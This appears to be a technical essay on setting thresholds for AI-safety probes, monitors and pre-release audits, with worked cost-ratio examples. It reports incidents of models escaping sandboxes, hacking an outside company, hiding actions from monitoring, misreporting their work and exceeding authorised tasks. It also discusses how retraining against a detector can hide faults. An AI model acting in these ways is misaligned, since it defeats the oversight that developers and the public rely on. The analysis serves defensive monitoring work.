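| Threshold | FPR | False alarms | Positives caught | Total cost, in false alarms |
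|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's J (m = 1) | 12.2% | 122,400 | 88 | 134,600 |
| Never raise an alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| From the costs (m = 10) | 1.6% | 15,700 | 57 | 58,800 |

At this cost ratio, an operator who used J would do worse than one who switched the detector off.

Smits objects to using J by default, without asking whether anyone holds the cost ratio it implies, but doesn't reject J altogether. When a disease is rare and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, a very high cost ratio may be right. The equivalent for a language model is a first-stage probe whose alarm only triggers another automatic check.

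### A cutoff of 0.5

Another default is to read a probe's output between 0 and 1 as a probability and compare it with 0.5. Researchers usually train such probes on roughly equal numbers of positives and negatives, so the output needs the same base-rate adjustment as the calibrated trojan probabilities.

Elkan proves that the adjustment is correct if the positives and the negatives each look the same in deployment as in training. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), it is a simple addition:

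log-odds in deployment = log-odds of the output + ln(π / (1 − π)) − ln(π_t / (1 − π_t)),

where π_t is the share of positives in the training data. With balanced training data the last term is zero. In TRAFFIC the middle term is ln(1/9,999), or −9.21. An output of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.60, so the corrected value is −4.61, which is a probability of about 1%.

| Probe output | Probability in TRAFFIC | Probability in MODELS |
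|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 67% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% | 95% |

An output of 0.5 is no evidence either way, so the corrected probability is just the base rate. A threshold of 0.5 therefore flags every case that looks even slightly more suspicious than average. For a calibrated probe trained on balanced data, this threshold also maximizes Youden's J and implies the same cost ratio of 9,999 in TRAFFIC.

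The developer can change the cutoff without retraining. When the training data are balanced, the odds implied by a calibrated output equal the likelihood ratio, so the developer should act when the output reaches m/(1 + m). This cutoff is 0.91 in TRAFFIC at a cost ratio of 1,000 and 0.33 in MODELS at a cost ratio of 99.

Some people instead change the mix of training examples until 0.5 becomes the right cutoff. Elkan's formula for this keeps only one in 99 of the negatives when the threshold probability is 1%. But Elkan argues that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce, and recommends training on the data as they are and then computing decisions from the probabilities.

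That advice depends on how accurate the probabilities are. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers tend to give values too close to 0 or 1 while still ranking cases well, and suggests finding the cutoff by experiment in that case. A probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred training examples may behave the same way. In TRAFFIC, an output of 0.99 corresponds to a 1% chance of a positive and an output of 0.999 to a 9% chance, and a small test set cannot show whether the probe's outputs are that accurate.

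*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) uses both defaults. It compares ways of detecting false answers on four sets of questions and statements, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It reports accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 for the probes and at the threshold that maximises J for the other detectors. About half of the answers in each set are false, so both choices amount to assuming equal costs for misses and false alarms, and the accuracies are a fair summary of performance on these data.

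These test sets would be a poor guide to deployment thresholds. On one of them, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B was right 97.9% of the time. If it makes errors at the same rate on true and false answers, and only one answer in 100 is false in ordinary use, about two in three of its alarms at the 0.5 cutoff would be wrong. This might be acceptable to someone who considers a missed falsehood 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which is the ratio the cutoff now implies.

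### The weights in the Gemini study

Google DeepMind's study of probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash is one of the few published cases in which a developer states the weights behind a threshold. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed. Kramár and colleagues had nine test sets, four of harmless prompts and five of attacks, and each gave its own error rate. They combined the error rates into a weighted average with these weights:

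- 50 for the FPR on "overtriggering" data, which are ordinary prompts unrelated to cybersecurity
- 5 for the miss rate on attacks
- 2 for the FPR on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

They chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average on validation data. They also trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best by the same measure, so the weights affected the choice of probe as well as the threshold.

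The list of datasets shows that only two sets entered the validation average, short ordinary prompts and short attacks. The hard negatives did not, so their weight of 2 had no influence on the threshold and affected only the final score on test data. (A separate table of sample sizes also gives validation counts for longer prompts, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, but none for hard negatives.) With the two sets listed, the threshold minimises

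(50 × FPR + 5 × miss rate) / 55.

At first sight, DeepMind seems to consider a false alarm ten times as bad as a missed attack. But these are weights on rates, and the two rates apply to groups of very different sizes in real traffic. The expected-cost formula multiplies the FPR by (1 − π) × C_FP and the miss rate by π × C_FN. If the first product is ten times the second, then m = 10 and

cost ratio = (1 − π) / (10π).

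| Share of prompts that are attacks | Cost ratio implied by 50 to 5 | Cost ratio implied by 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (the validation data) | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the weights make a missed attack count about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm on an ordinary prompt. That ratio is defensible, and it is nearly the reverse of what the weights appear to imply when read without a base rate. Kramár and colleagues give rarity as a reason for the weights, though they write "true negatives are very rare" where they must mean attacks. They don't give a base rate, so a reader can't tell whether the implied ratio is 100 or 10,000.

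The last column is there because they first gave misses a weight of 1. This produced few false alarms but far too many misses, so they raised the weight to 5. The published results for their selected probe design under both weightings are below.

| Test set | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary coding prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, hard negatives | 2.01% | 6.71% |
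| Misses, short attacks | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Misses, attacks rewritten as stories | 69.61% | 42.46% |

In a million prompts with 100 short attacks, the change would catch about eight more attacks and add about 4,900 false alarms, or about 600 per extra attack. The line between the two operating points has a slope of 16.6. In theory, the slope should lie between 10 and 50, the values that the two weightings imply, and it does, even though the threshold came from different data and the two columns may come from different training runs.

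People often don't know what cost ratio they hold until they see what it leads to, so revising the weights after seeing the results can be reasonable, even though it may look like cheating. The revision would have been easier to judge if the researchers had stated how many false alarms they would accept per extra attack caught.

The low weight on hard negatives is harder to interpret, because a weight on an error rate reflects both the harm of each error and how common that kind of prompt is. Kramár and colleagues consider occasional false alarms on these security questions acceptable. But if security questions made up 1% of harmless traffic, weights of 50 on ordinary prompts and 2 on hard negatives would make each false alarm on a security question about four times as bad as one on an ordinary prompt. The weights make it the less serious error only if security questions are more than about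 4% of harmless traffic.

In an early automated search for better probe designs, the researchers used a different rule, minimising the largest of several weighted error rates, with a weight of 200 on ordinary false alarms and 4 on misses. If those two terms are the largest, the minimum is where they are equal, which is where the ROC curve meets the line on which the miss rate is 50 times the FPR. That point depends on the curve, so the rule doesn't correspond to a fixed cost ratio.

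### A third option

Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade with two thresholds. It clears prompts whose probe score is below the lower threshold, raises an alarm for those above the upper one, and passes the rest to a language model. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

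The cost rule extends to this case. If a second check costs K and is always right, checking is the best option when p lies between K/C_FN and 1 − K/C_FP. With a cost ratio of 1,000 and a check that costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, the range is 0.01% to 90%. The lower limit equals the base rate in TRAFFIC, so the operator should check every transcript that looks even slightly more suspicious than average. With the normal-model detector above, this means about 122,000 checks per million transcripts, which is feasible for an automatic classifier but not for people.

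### Capping the false positive rate

An operator with few reviewers may not need a cost ratio and can instead use the Neyman-Pearson rule, which sets a maximum FPR and picks the detector and threshold with the highest TPR within it. On the ROC plot, Provost and Fawcett replace the sloping cost line with a vertical line at the maximum FPR and choose the curve that is highest there. The rule comes from hypothesis testing, and *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021) dates its use in classification to this century. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) presents the rule and explicit costs as the two main ways to handle errors of unequal seriousness.

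*Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) recommends the rule for problems such as disease screening, where some consequences, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to express as costs. Not having to specify those costs is an advantage, but a cap still implies a cost ratio. The cap is the best policy only for someone whose m equals the slope of the ROC curve at the chosen threshold. The table gives the implied ratios for the normal-model detector with an AUC of 0.95.

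| Maximum FPR | TPR | Slope of the curve | Implied cost ratio, TRAFFIC | Implied cost ratio, MODELS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22% | 88 | 110 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 50% | 15 | 670 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 75% | 3.1 | 3,300 | 16 |

The same 1% cap implies very different cost ratios in the two examples. In TRAFFIC it fits someone who thinks a miss is 670 times as bad as a false alarm. In MODELS it fits someone who thinks releasing a misaligned model is only about three times as bad as delaying a sound one, and few people would say so openly. If the detector improves to an AUC of 0.99 and the cap stays at 1%, the implied ratio rises to about 1,060 in TRAFFIC and 5.2 in MODELS.

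A cap on the FPR is nevertheless often the better policy for flagging transcripts. Reviewers can read a limited number, and almost everything they read is a false alarm, so the FPR determines their workload whatever the base rate is. A cost-based threshold depends on the base rate, which the operator may know only to within a factor of ten and which attackers can change from week to week. The operator can measure the FPR well because harmless traffic is plentiful. However, *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* warns that a classifier that approaches the best possible one as data accumulate cannot guarantee the cap on any finite sample. A company may also have promised its customers to block no more than a certain share of honest requests.

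If the operator can review only a fixed number of cases, they can cap the number of flags directly. Provost and Fawcett describe a workforce that can handle K cases, where the operator should flag the K most suspicious. With 1,000 reviews per million transcripts in TRAFFIC, A would find 60 of the 100 positives and B would probably find none. Flores and colleagues treat such quotas as a separate problem, because flagging one case means leaving out another, and the threshold probability then depends on how many suspicious cases arrive.

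Hard limits on the FPR can make detectors harder to compare. Kramár and colleagues tried them and found them "too confusing due to discontinuities". Their validation data has 8,283 ordinary prompts, so a 0.1% limit allows eight false alarms, and a probe with nine would fail no matter how many more attacks it caught.

An operator with a cap on the FPR can sometimes catch more positives by mixing detectors. At an FPR of 10%, A catches 64% of positives and B catches 25%. If the operator sets each detector at the corner of its ROC curve and sends a random quarter of cases to B and the rest to A, the FPR is still 10% but the TPR is 70%. Provost and Fawcett prove that such mixtures can reach any point on the hull. However, mixtures are risky against attackers. Kramár and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds because someone who can retry a request may keep going until it is randomly sent to the more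 lenient detector.

When a detector is used to decide whether to stop a release, it is natural to cap the miss rate. The Neyman-Pearson rule can cap either type of error, and *Imbalanced classification* (2020) labels the classes so that the capped error is a miss of the rare class. With the miss rate capped at 5%, B would halt 38% of sound models and A would halt 87.5%, so B is the better choice, as it was in the cost calculation at a ratio of 99. A developer can defend such a cap without having to quantify how bad a catastrophe would be. The cap is harder to verify than one on false alarms, because checking it requires misaligned models, and testbeds contain few of them.

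## The costs of halting a deployment and of missing a misaligned model

The argument for halting a release on modest evidence has two premises:

- Releasing a misaligned model may do harm that nobody can undo.
- A developer can lift a halt later, so halting a sound model costs only a delay.

If both premises are true, a miss is far worse than a false halt, so the threshold probability is low. At a cost ratio of 99, the developer should halt any model with at least a 1% chance of being misaligned. Both premises are roughly right, but each omits something that can change the ratio by a factor of ten or more.

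### What a miss costs after other safeguards

An audit is rarely the last safeguard. After release, monitors may catch a misaligned model's harmful actions, and the developer may withdraw the model before it does much damage. A miss should therefore be weighed by the harm expected despite these safeguards. If a miss would be as bad as 1,000 false halts without them, it is equivalent to fewer than 1,000 when they are in place.

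| Share of the harm that later safeguards prevent | Cost ratio | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 100 | 1% |
| 99% | 10 | 9% |

In MODELS, where 2% of models are misaligned, a developer that considers missing a misaligned model 100 times as bad as halting an aligned one should still halt by default. If it considers a miss only 10 times as bad, it should release by default and halt only the models that the audit flags.

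OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a safeguard for training runs and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Probes check every token the model produces and pass suspicious activity to more capable automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff. OpenAI expects the staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity itself.

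On September 20, 2026, a research model in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. If people take hours to act on an alarm, a monitor's TPR overstates how much harm it prevents.

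Monitoring had failed more seriously in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research later found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. These cases mostly involve models inside a company, but they make the 99% in the table look optimistic.

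The relevant share of harm prevented by later safeguards is the share for models that the audit missed, which is probably lower than the share for misaligned models in general. A model that hides its intentions well enough to pass an audit may also hide them from a monitor, especially if the audit and the monitor both use probes. If later safeguards prevent 90% of the harm from misaligned models on average, but only 50% of the harm from those that passed the audit, then a miss-to-halt cost ratio of 100 based on the average should be 500.

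A developer that runs a model on its own servers can limit the harm by switching it off. If it publishes the weights, it cannot recall them and loses most of its ability to monitor the model. The argument for a low threshold is therefore stronger for open-weight releases.

### What halts cost in 2026

Developers halted their own work several times in 2026, mostly by pausing training. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI says securing its research environments has brought "great cost and delays", but gives no figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for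 two weeks* (2026) notes that the largest planned training runs were still on hold at the time.

After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training, evaluations and tool use with its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to have AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI would have wanted to know about these flaws even if the original alarm had been false, so finding them partly made up for the delay.

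The clearest case of a halted release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October but shelved on September 28, based on internal tests of its behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failing to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) says that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

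Anthropic had no incident of its own to respond to when it said on November 30 that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays".

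Neither OpenAI's description of its monitoring nor these reports on GPT-6.1 Astra specify what score on an interpretability detector would stop a release. The 30-minute rule comes closest to a published halting rule, but it applies to an activity in progress, and OpenAI doesn't say how high a probe's score must be to start the escalation. The September alert may have begun with a probe, but Mint attributes it only to the monitoring system.

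These events do show how long a halt can realistically last. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter techtrenches.dev, describes the longest, Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model from February to June. Suppose that missing a misaligned model is as bad as delaying a sound one by ten years, and that the harm of a delay is proportional to its length.

| Length of halt | Example from 2026 | Cost ratio | Threshold probability |
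|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | OpenAI's September pause | 332 | 0.3% |
| 2 weeks | OpenAI's August pause | 261 | 0.4% |
| 6 weeks | Anthropic's training delay | 87 | 1.1% |
| 4 months | Anthropic's delay of Mythos | 30 | 3.2% |

The ten-year figure is made up, and someone who fears a catastrophe would choose a much larger one. But however bad a developer thinks a miss would be, it needs about ten times as much evidence to justify a four-month halt as an 11-day one. Short halts to investigate are therefore easy to justify.

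The assumption that a halt only delays a model is weakest when nobody knows how to end the halt. OpenAI could resume training once it had repaired its sandboxes, but making a persistent model stay within its instructions may be much harder. If the halt lasts long enough, the model becomes obsolete and its whole value is lost, including whatever its users would have gained from it.

### Rivals who release meanwhile

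*OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026) points out that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back.

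Competition lowers the cost ratio in two ways. It makes a false halt more damaging to the developer, who loses customers as well as time. It can also reduce the harm that a correct halt prevents. If a rival's equally dangerous model replaces the halted one half of the time, halting prevents only half of the harm, and a ratio of 100 falls to 50. Competition may also weaken a promise to halt. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Anthropic's revised safety policy no longer includes a promise to pause development.

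One reply is that rivals can halt too. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026, and both chief executives called for a slower pace. But a halt encourages others more if they can check it, and the techtrenches.dev newsletter objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. Anthropic wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Such a law would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of waiting, at least among the companies it covered.

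When a developer loses customers to a sound rival model, the world loses less than the developer does, because those customers still get most of the benefit. The developer bears much of the cost of a false halt, while much of the harm from a miss falls on other people, so its cost ratio will tend to be lower than the public's. This is a good reason not to let the developer alone choose the threshold.

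The stock market's reaction does not establish how expensive halts are. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, and the company's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The price would probably have risen whatever investors thought of halts.

### False alarms and the people who receive them

A low threshold produces many false halts, and managers who have seen several may start to overrule the audit. In MODELS, the audit catches 16 of 20 misaligned models and halts 49 sound ones. At a cost ratio of 99, the four misses and 49 false halts are together as bad as 445 false halts. If a stricter threshold caught 12 misaligned models and halted five sound ones, its errors would be as bad as 797 false halts. The lower threshold is much better if managers obey every alarm, but the stricter one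 is better if they obey all of its alarms and fewer than 77% of those from the lower threshold.

This objection is stronger for monitoring traffic than for audits. A developer that audits five models a year at an FPR of 5% can expect one false halt every four years, which is hardly enough to cause alarm fatigue. Fatigue could still set in if the developer runs dozens of tests on each model and halts whenever any of them raises an alarm. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a sensible precaution, because staff must show that an alarm is false before they can disregard it.

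### Retraining against the detector

After a halt, a developer who still wants to deploy the model is likely to retrain it until the audit no longer raises an alarm. This may remove the fault, or only the signal that the detector relied on.

Suppose the developer in MODELS retrains all 65 flagged models until they pass. Retraining fixes 12 of the 16 misaligned ones but only hides the fault in the other four. The developer then releases eight misaligned models that passed the audit, these four and the four it originally missed. At a cost ratio of 99, the total cost is equivalent to 841 false halts, nearly double the original 445 but still much less than the 1,980 from releasing everything without an audit. If retraining hid the fault in all 16, the developer would release all 20 misaligned models and would have delayed 49 sound ones without any benefit.

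Of the 65 retrained models that pass, four (6.2%) are misaligned, compared with 0.43% of the models that passed the first time. A developer whose threshold for halting is a 1% chance of misalignment should keep halting the retrained models unless retraining fixes at least 96% of the misaligned ones.

There is little direct evidence on how often training hides a fault in this way. A second-hand summary, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, describes a related case that OpenAI disclosed in May 2026. OpenAI had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning, which could in theory teach a model to hide its thinking. It found no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor. That is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI trained on written reasoning by accident, whereas a developer with a launch date to meet would be retraining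 against the detector on purpose.

The usual remedy is to keep one detector out of training and use it only for the final audit. This protection weakens with repeated use. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the first to pass is selecting for models that get past the detector, even though no version was trained on its score.

### An unknown base rate

No one knows what share of new models are misaligned, but the developer can still work out the decision for a range of base rates and see where it changes. The table does this for the MODELS audit, using the three base rates considered earlier.

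| Base rate | Probability of misalignment after an alarm | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.1% | 0.04% |
| 2% | 24.6% | 0.43% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |

With a threshold of 1%, the developer should halt a flagged model at all three base rates. The base rate affects the decision only when a model passes. The developer should release a passing model if the base rate is 0.2% or 2%, but not if it is 10%, because the risk is still too high.

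Solving for the base rates at which the best decision changes gives the range in which the developer should halt the models the audit flags and release the rest.

| Cost ratio | Follow the audit if the base rate is between |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% and 32% |
| 99 | 0.06% and 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.006% and 0.5% |

Each range spans a factor of more than 50, so a rough guess is often enough. (Outside the range the audit cannot affect the decision, which a later section takes up.)

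If the range of plausible base rates crosses one of these limits, a developer deciding about one model should use the average base rate, weighted by how plausible each value is. If 0.2%, 2% and 10% are equally plausible, the average is 4.1%. A pass then lowers the probability of misalignment to 0.88%, just under the threshold, so the developer should release the model. The 10% value contributes most of that average, so the decision about a passed model depends mainly on how plausible 10% is. A developer who plans for the worst case in the range would halt every model. This is hard to defend as a general rule, since someone can always propose a higher base rate.

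The base rate also depends on what counts as misaligned. If exceeding instructions or misreporting actions is enough, GPT-6.1 Astra qualifies, and the base rate among the most capable models may be well above 10%. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, though this figure counts affected organisations, not models. If only a model that deliberately works against its developers counts, the base rate is probably much lower, but a miss is far worse. A developer should use the same definition to estimate both the base rate and the harm from a miss.

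When misaligned models are rare, the best threshold is easier to choose because it depends almost entirely on the base rate multiplied by the cost ratio. A base rate of 2% with a cost ratio of 100 gives nearly the same threshold as a base rate of 0.2% with a cost ratio of 1,000, so two people who disagree about both numbers may still agree about when to halt.

### Options between halting and releasing

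Besides halting a deployment or going ahead with it, a developer can release the model to a few customers, disable some of its abilities or test it again. 吕 reports that Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 with protections that restrict high-risk hacking requests and send some tasks to other models. Scripps News reports that Anthropic waits 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones.

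Such options change the thresholds. Suppose a limited release costs a tenth as much as a halt if the model is sound, and allows a tenth of the harm if it is misaligned. At a cost ratio of 99, the best action depends on the probability of misalignment as follows.

| Probability of misalignment | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.11% | Full release |
| 0.11% to 8.3% | Limited release |
| Above 8.3% | Halt |

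If the developer can only release fully or halt, it should halt once the probability of misalignment reaches 1%. Adding the option of a limited release raises that threshold to 8.3%, and the developer should choose the limited release for probabilities between 0.11% and 8.3%. In MODELS, a model that passes the audit has a 0.43% chance of being misaligned, so it should get a limited release. Modest evidence can still justify action, though often something milder than a halt.

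The result depends on the limited release preventing 90% of the harm. If a misaligned model behaves well while only a few trusted customers use it, the developer learns nothing from that stage and may widen access with false confidence.

### A second audit

Another option is to run a second audit. Suppose it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and that its errors are independent of the original audit's, both among misaligned models and among aligned ones. The 1,000 models in MODELS then divide as follows.

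| Original audit | New audit | Misaligned | Sound | Probability of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 14.4 | 2.5 | 85.5% |
| Alarm | Pass | 1.6 | 46.6 | 3.3% |
| Pass | Alarm | 3.6 | 46.6 | 7.2% |
| Pass | Pass | 0.4 | 884.5 | 0.05% |

With a threshold of 1%, the developer should halt the release after an alarm without waiting for the new audit to confirm it. A pass on the new audit would lower the probability of misalignment from 24.6% to only 3.3%, which is still above the threshold. Halting also has the lower expected cost at a cost ratio of 99.

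| Rule for halting | Misaligned models released | Sound models halted | Cost per model, in false halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original audit alone | 4 | 49 | 0.45 |
| Both audits must raise an alarm | 5.6 | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| Either alarm is enough | 0.4 | 95.6 | 0.14 |

Requiring both alarms is worse than not having the new audit. It avoids about 47 false halts but releases 1.6 more misaligned models, which at this ratio are as bad as 158 false halts.

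The best rule depends on the cost ratio. The developer should halt only when both audits raise an alarm if the ratio is below about 13, and when either does if it is above about 29. Between those values, the developer should ignore the original audit and follow the new one, which is more accurate.

If the developer cannot run the new audit on every model, it should retest those for which the result could change the decision. When a miss counts as much as 99 false halts, these are the 935 models that passed the original audit. Retesting them catches 3.6 more misaligned models and halts 47 more sound ones, and the net gain per retest is equivalent to avoiding about a third of a false halt. Retesting could clear any of the 65 models that failed only if the new audit were much more sensitive, with a TPR of at least 97% at the same FPR.

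### Two probes on the same activations

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent, which would fail for two probes on the same activations. If a model does not represent its deception at the layer they read, neither probe can find it. If both were trained on the same examples, they will have learned the same accidental clues. Two probes trained on Li and colleagues' web pages, for example, might both raise an alarm at any banner. Any quirk of the text or of the model's processing also reaches both probes.

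In the extreme case, the new audit raises an alarm on every model that the original one flagged, sound or misaligned, and catches two more misaligned models. The new audit's alarm then adds no information to the original's, so a model with two alarms has a 24.6% probability of being misaligned, not 85.5%. Halting on either alarm costs 0.25 per model instead of 0.14, no better than using the new audit alone. A developer who assumed the audits were independent would be badly overconfident that models with two alarms were misaligned and that models with two passes were sound, since 0.2% of the latter would be misaligned instead of 0.05%.

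A detector that uses different evidence, such as a language model that reads transcripts, should share fewer errors with a probe. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations and combined the probes' scores with those of separate language models. The combination beat both the probe and the language model, even when the language model was much weaker. Their errors therefore did not overlap completely, but they may not have been independent, since averaging partly dependent scores can also help.

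Gemini 2.5 Flash and the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected also seem to have different weaknesses. The probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks and Flash missed 8.7%, but on attacks rewritten as stories the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. Flash also raised twice as many false alarms as the probe on harmless security questions. Despite these differences, an attacker can look for a prompt that gets past both.

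### Cascades for flagging prompts

Running a second test on every prompt is too expensive when deciding which prompts to flag. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested sends a prompt to Gemini only when the probe's score falls between two cutoffs. To find the best cutoffs for each level of spending, they started by sending every prompt to Gemini, then let the probe decide the prompts with the lowest and highest scores, working inwards from both ends. At each step they chose the end where using the probe added the least weighted error per call saved. Sometimes the error fell because the probe was right where Gemini was wrong, so past a certain point, sending more prompts to Gemini increased both the error and the expense.

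They report that a cascade with Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Flash alone had a weighted error of 2.04%, and the probe alone had 2.64%. The cascade's error appears only on a graph, and the error bars of most settings overlap. They also tried many cutoffs on the test data and took their results from the same data. This may make the results look slightly better than they are, though they think adjusting a single quantity has too little effect to matter. The cost saving is convincing, but the improvement in accuracy is not established.

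The share of prompts sent to Flash is also uncertain. Kramár and colleagues give 8% in one place and about 3% in another for what seems to be the same setting. If all prompts cost about the same to check, neither share matches a fiftieth of the cost, so the one-fiftieth figure probably comes from a cheaper setting.

McKenzie and colleagues instead rank all conversations by probe score, send a fixed share closest to the median to the language model, and average its score with the probe's. They use the median rather than 0.5 as the midpoint because the probe's outputs were poorly calibrated. They also tried sending the conversations with the highest or lowest scores, but sending those near the median gave the most consistent results.

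The median worked because half of the conversations in each of their test sets were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between the two classes. In TRAFFIC, one transcript in 10,000 is positive, so the median score belongs to an ordinary harmless transcript. For the normal-model detector with an AUC of 0.95, the middle 10% of scores would contain fewer than one of the 100 positives on average, while the top 10% would contain about 85. An operator with rare positives should therefore send the highest scores to the second stage, or set two cutoffs based on costs, as Kramár and colleagues did.

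McKenzie and colleagues' probe needed a second stage. At an FPR of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. They conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They consider probes more promising as a first filter at FPRs of 20% to 40%, because a false alarm at that stage uses only the computing power for a second look. In TRAFFIC, that would mean at least 200,000 second looks per million transcripts.

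## Net benefit and decision curves

Comparing audits by expected cost requires choosing a cost ratio first. Net benefit measures the same gains and losses in a different unit, and a decision curve plots it at every ratio so that audits can be compared across all of them. The plot also includes the policies of always halting and always releasing, which need no detector. An audit is worth running only if it has a higher net benefit than both.

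### Counting in true positives

If a detector examines N cases and the threshold probability is p, then

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p),

where TP is the number of true positives and FP the number of false alarms. The first term is the share of all cases that are positives the detector catches. The second subtracts the false alarms after converting them into the same unit. The conversion rate, p/(1 − p), is the reciprocal of the cost ratio. At p = 1% it is 1/99, so 99 false halts cancel out one caught misaligned model. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare this to a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, and must convert one into the other to find the profit.

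Of every 1,000 models, the MODELS audit catches 16 misaligned ones and halts 49 sound ones. At p = 1%, its net benefit is 0.016 − 0.049/99, or 0.0155. It is therefore as good as an imaginary audit that catches 15.5 misaligned models per 1,000 and never halts a sound one.

Misses don't appear in the formula, but each one lowers the first term by reducing the number of true positives. Dividing the expected cost per case by the cost of a miss shows the connection:

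expected cost / C_FN = π × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × FPR × p/(1 − p) = π − net benefit.

Net benefit is thus the base rate minus the expected cost, measured in misses. At a cost ratio of 99, the expected cost of the MODELS audit's errors is 0.445 false halts per model, or 0.0045 misses. Subtracting this from the base rate of 0.02 gives a net benefit of 0.0155. A perfect detector has a net benefit equal to the base rate. At any given value of p, the policy with the highest net benefit also has the lowest expected cost.

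Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), where they applied it to models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles. They wanted to account for the consequences of errors without collecting separate data on costs. They started from the idea that the risk at which a patient would choose treatment shows how the patient weighs false positives against false negatives.

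### Always halting and always releasing

Always releasing raises no alarms, so its net benefit is 0. Always halting catches every misaligned model and halts every sound one, so its net benefit is π − (1 − π) × p/(1 − p). The table compares both with the audit in MODELS.

| Threshold probability | Cost ratio | Always release | Always halt | Follow the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 0 | 0.0190 | 0.0160 |
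| 1% | 99 | 0 | 0.0101 | 0.0155 |
| 2% | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0.0150 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | −0.0889 | 0.0106 |
| 25% | 3 | 0 | −0.3067 | −0.0003 |

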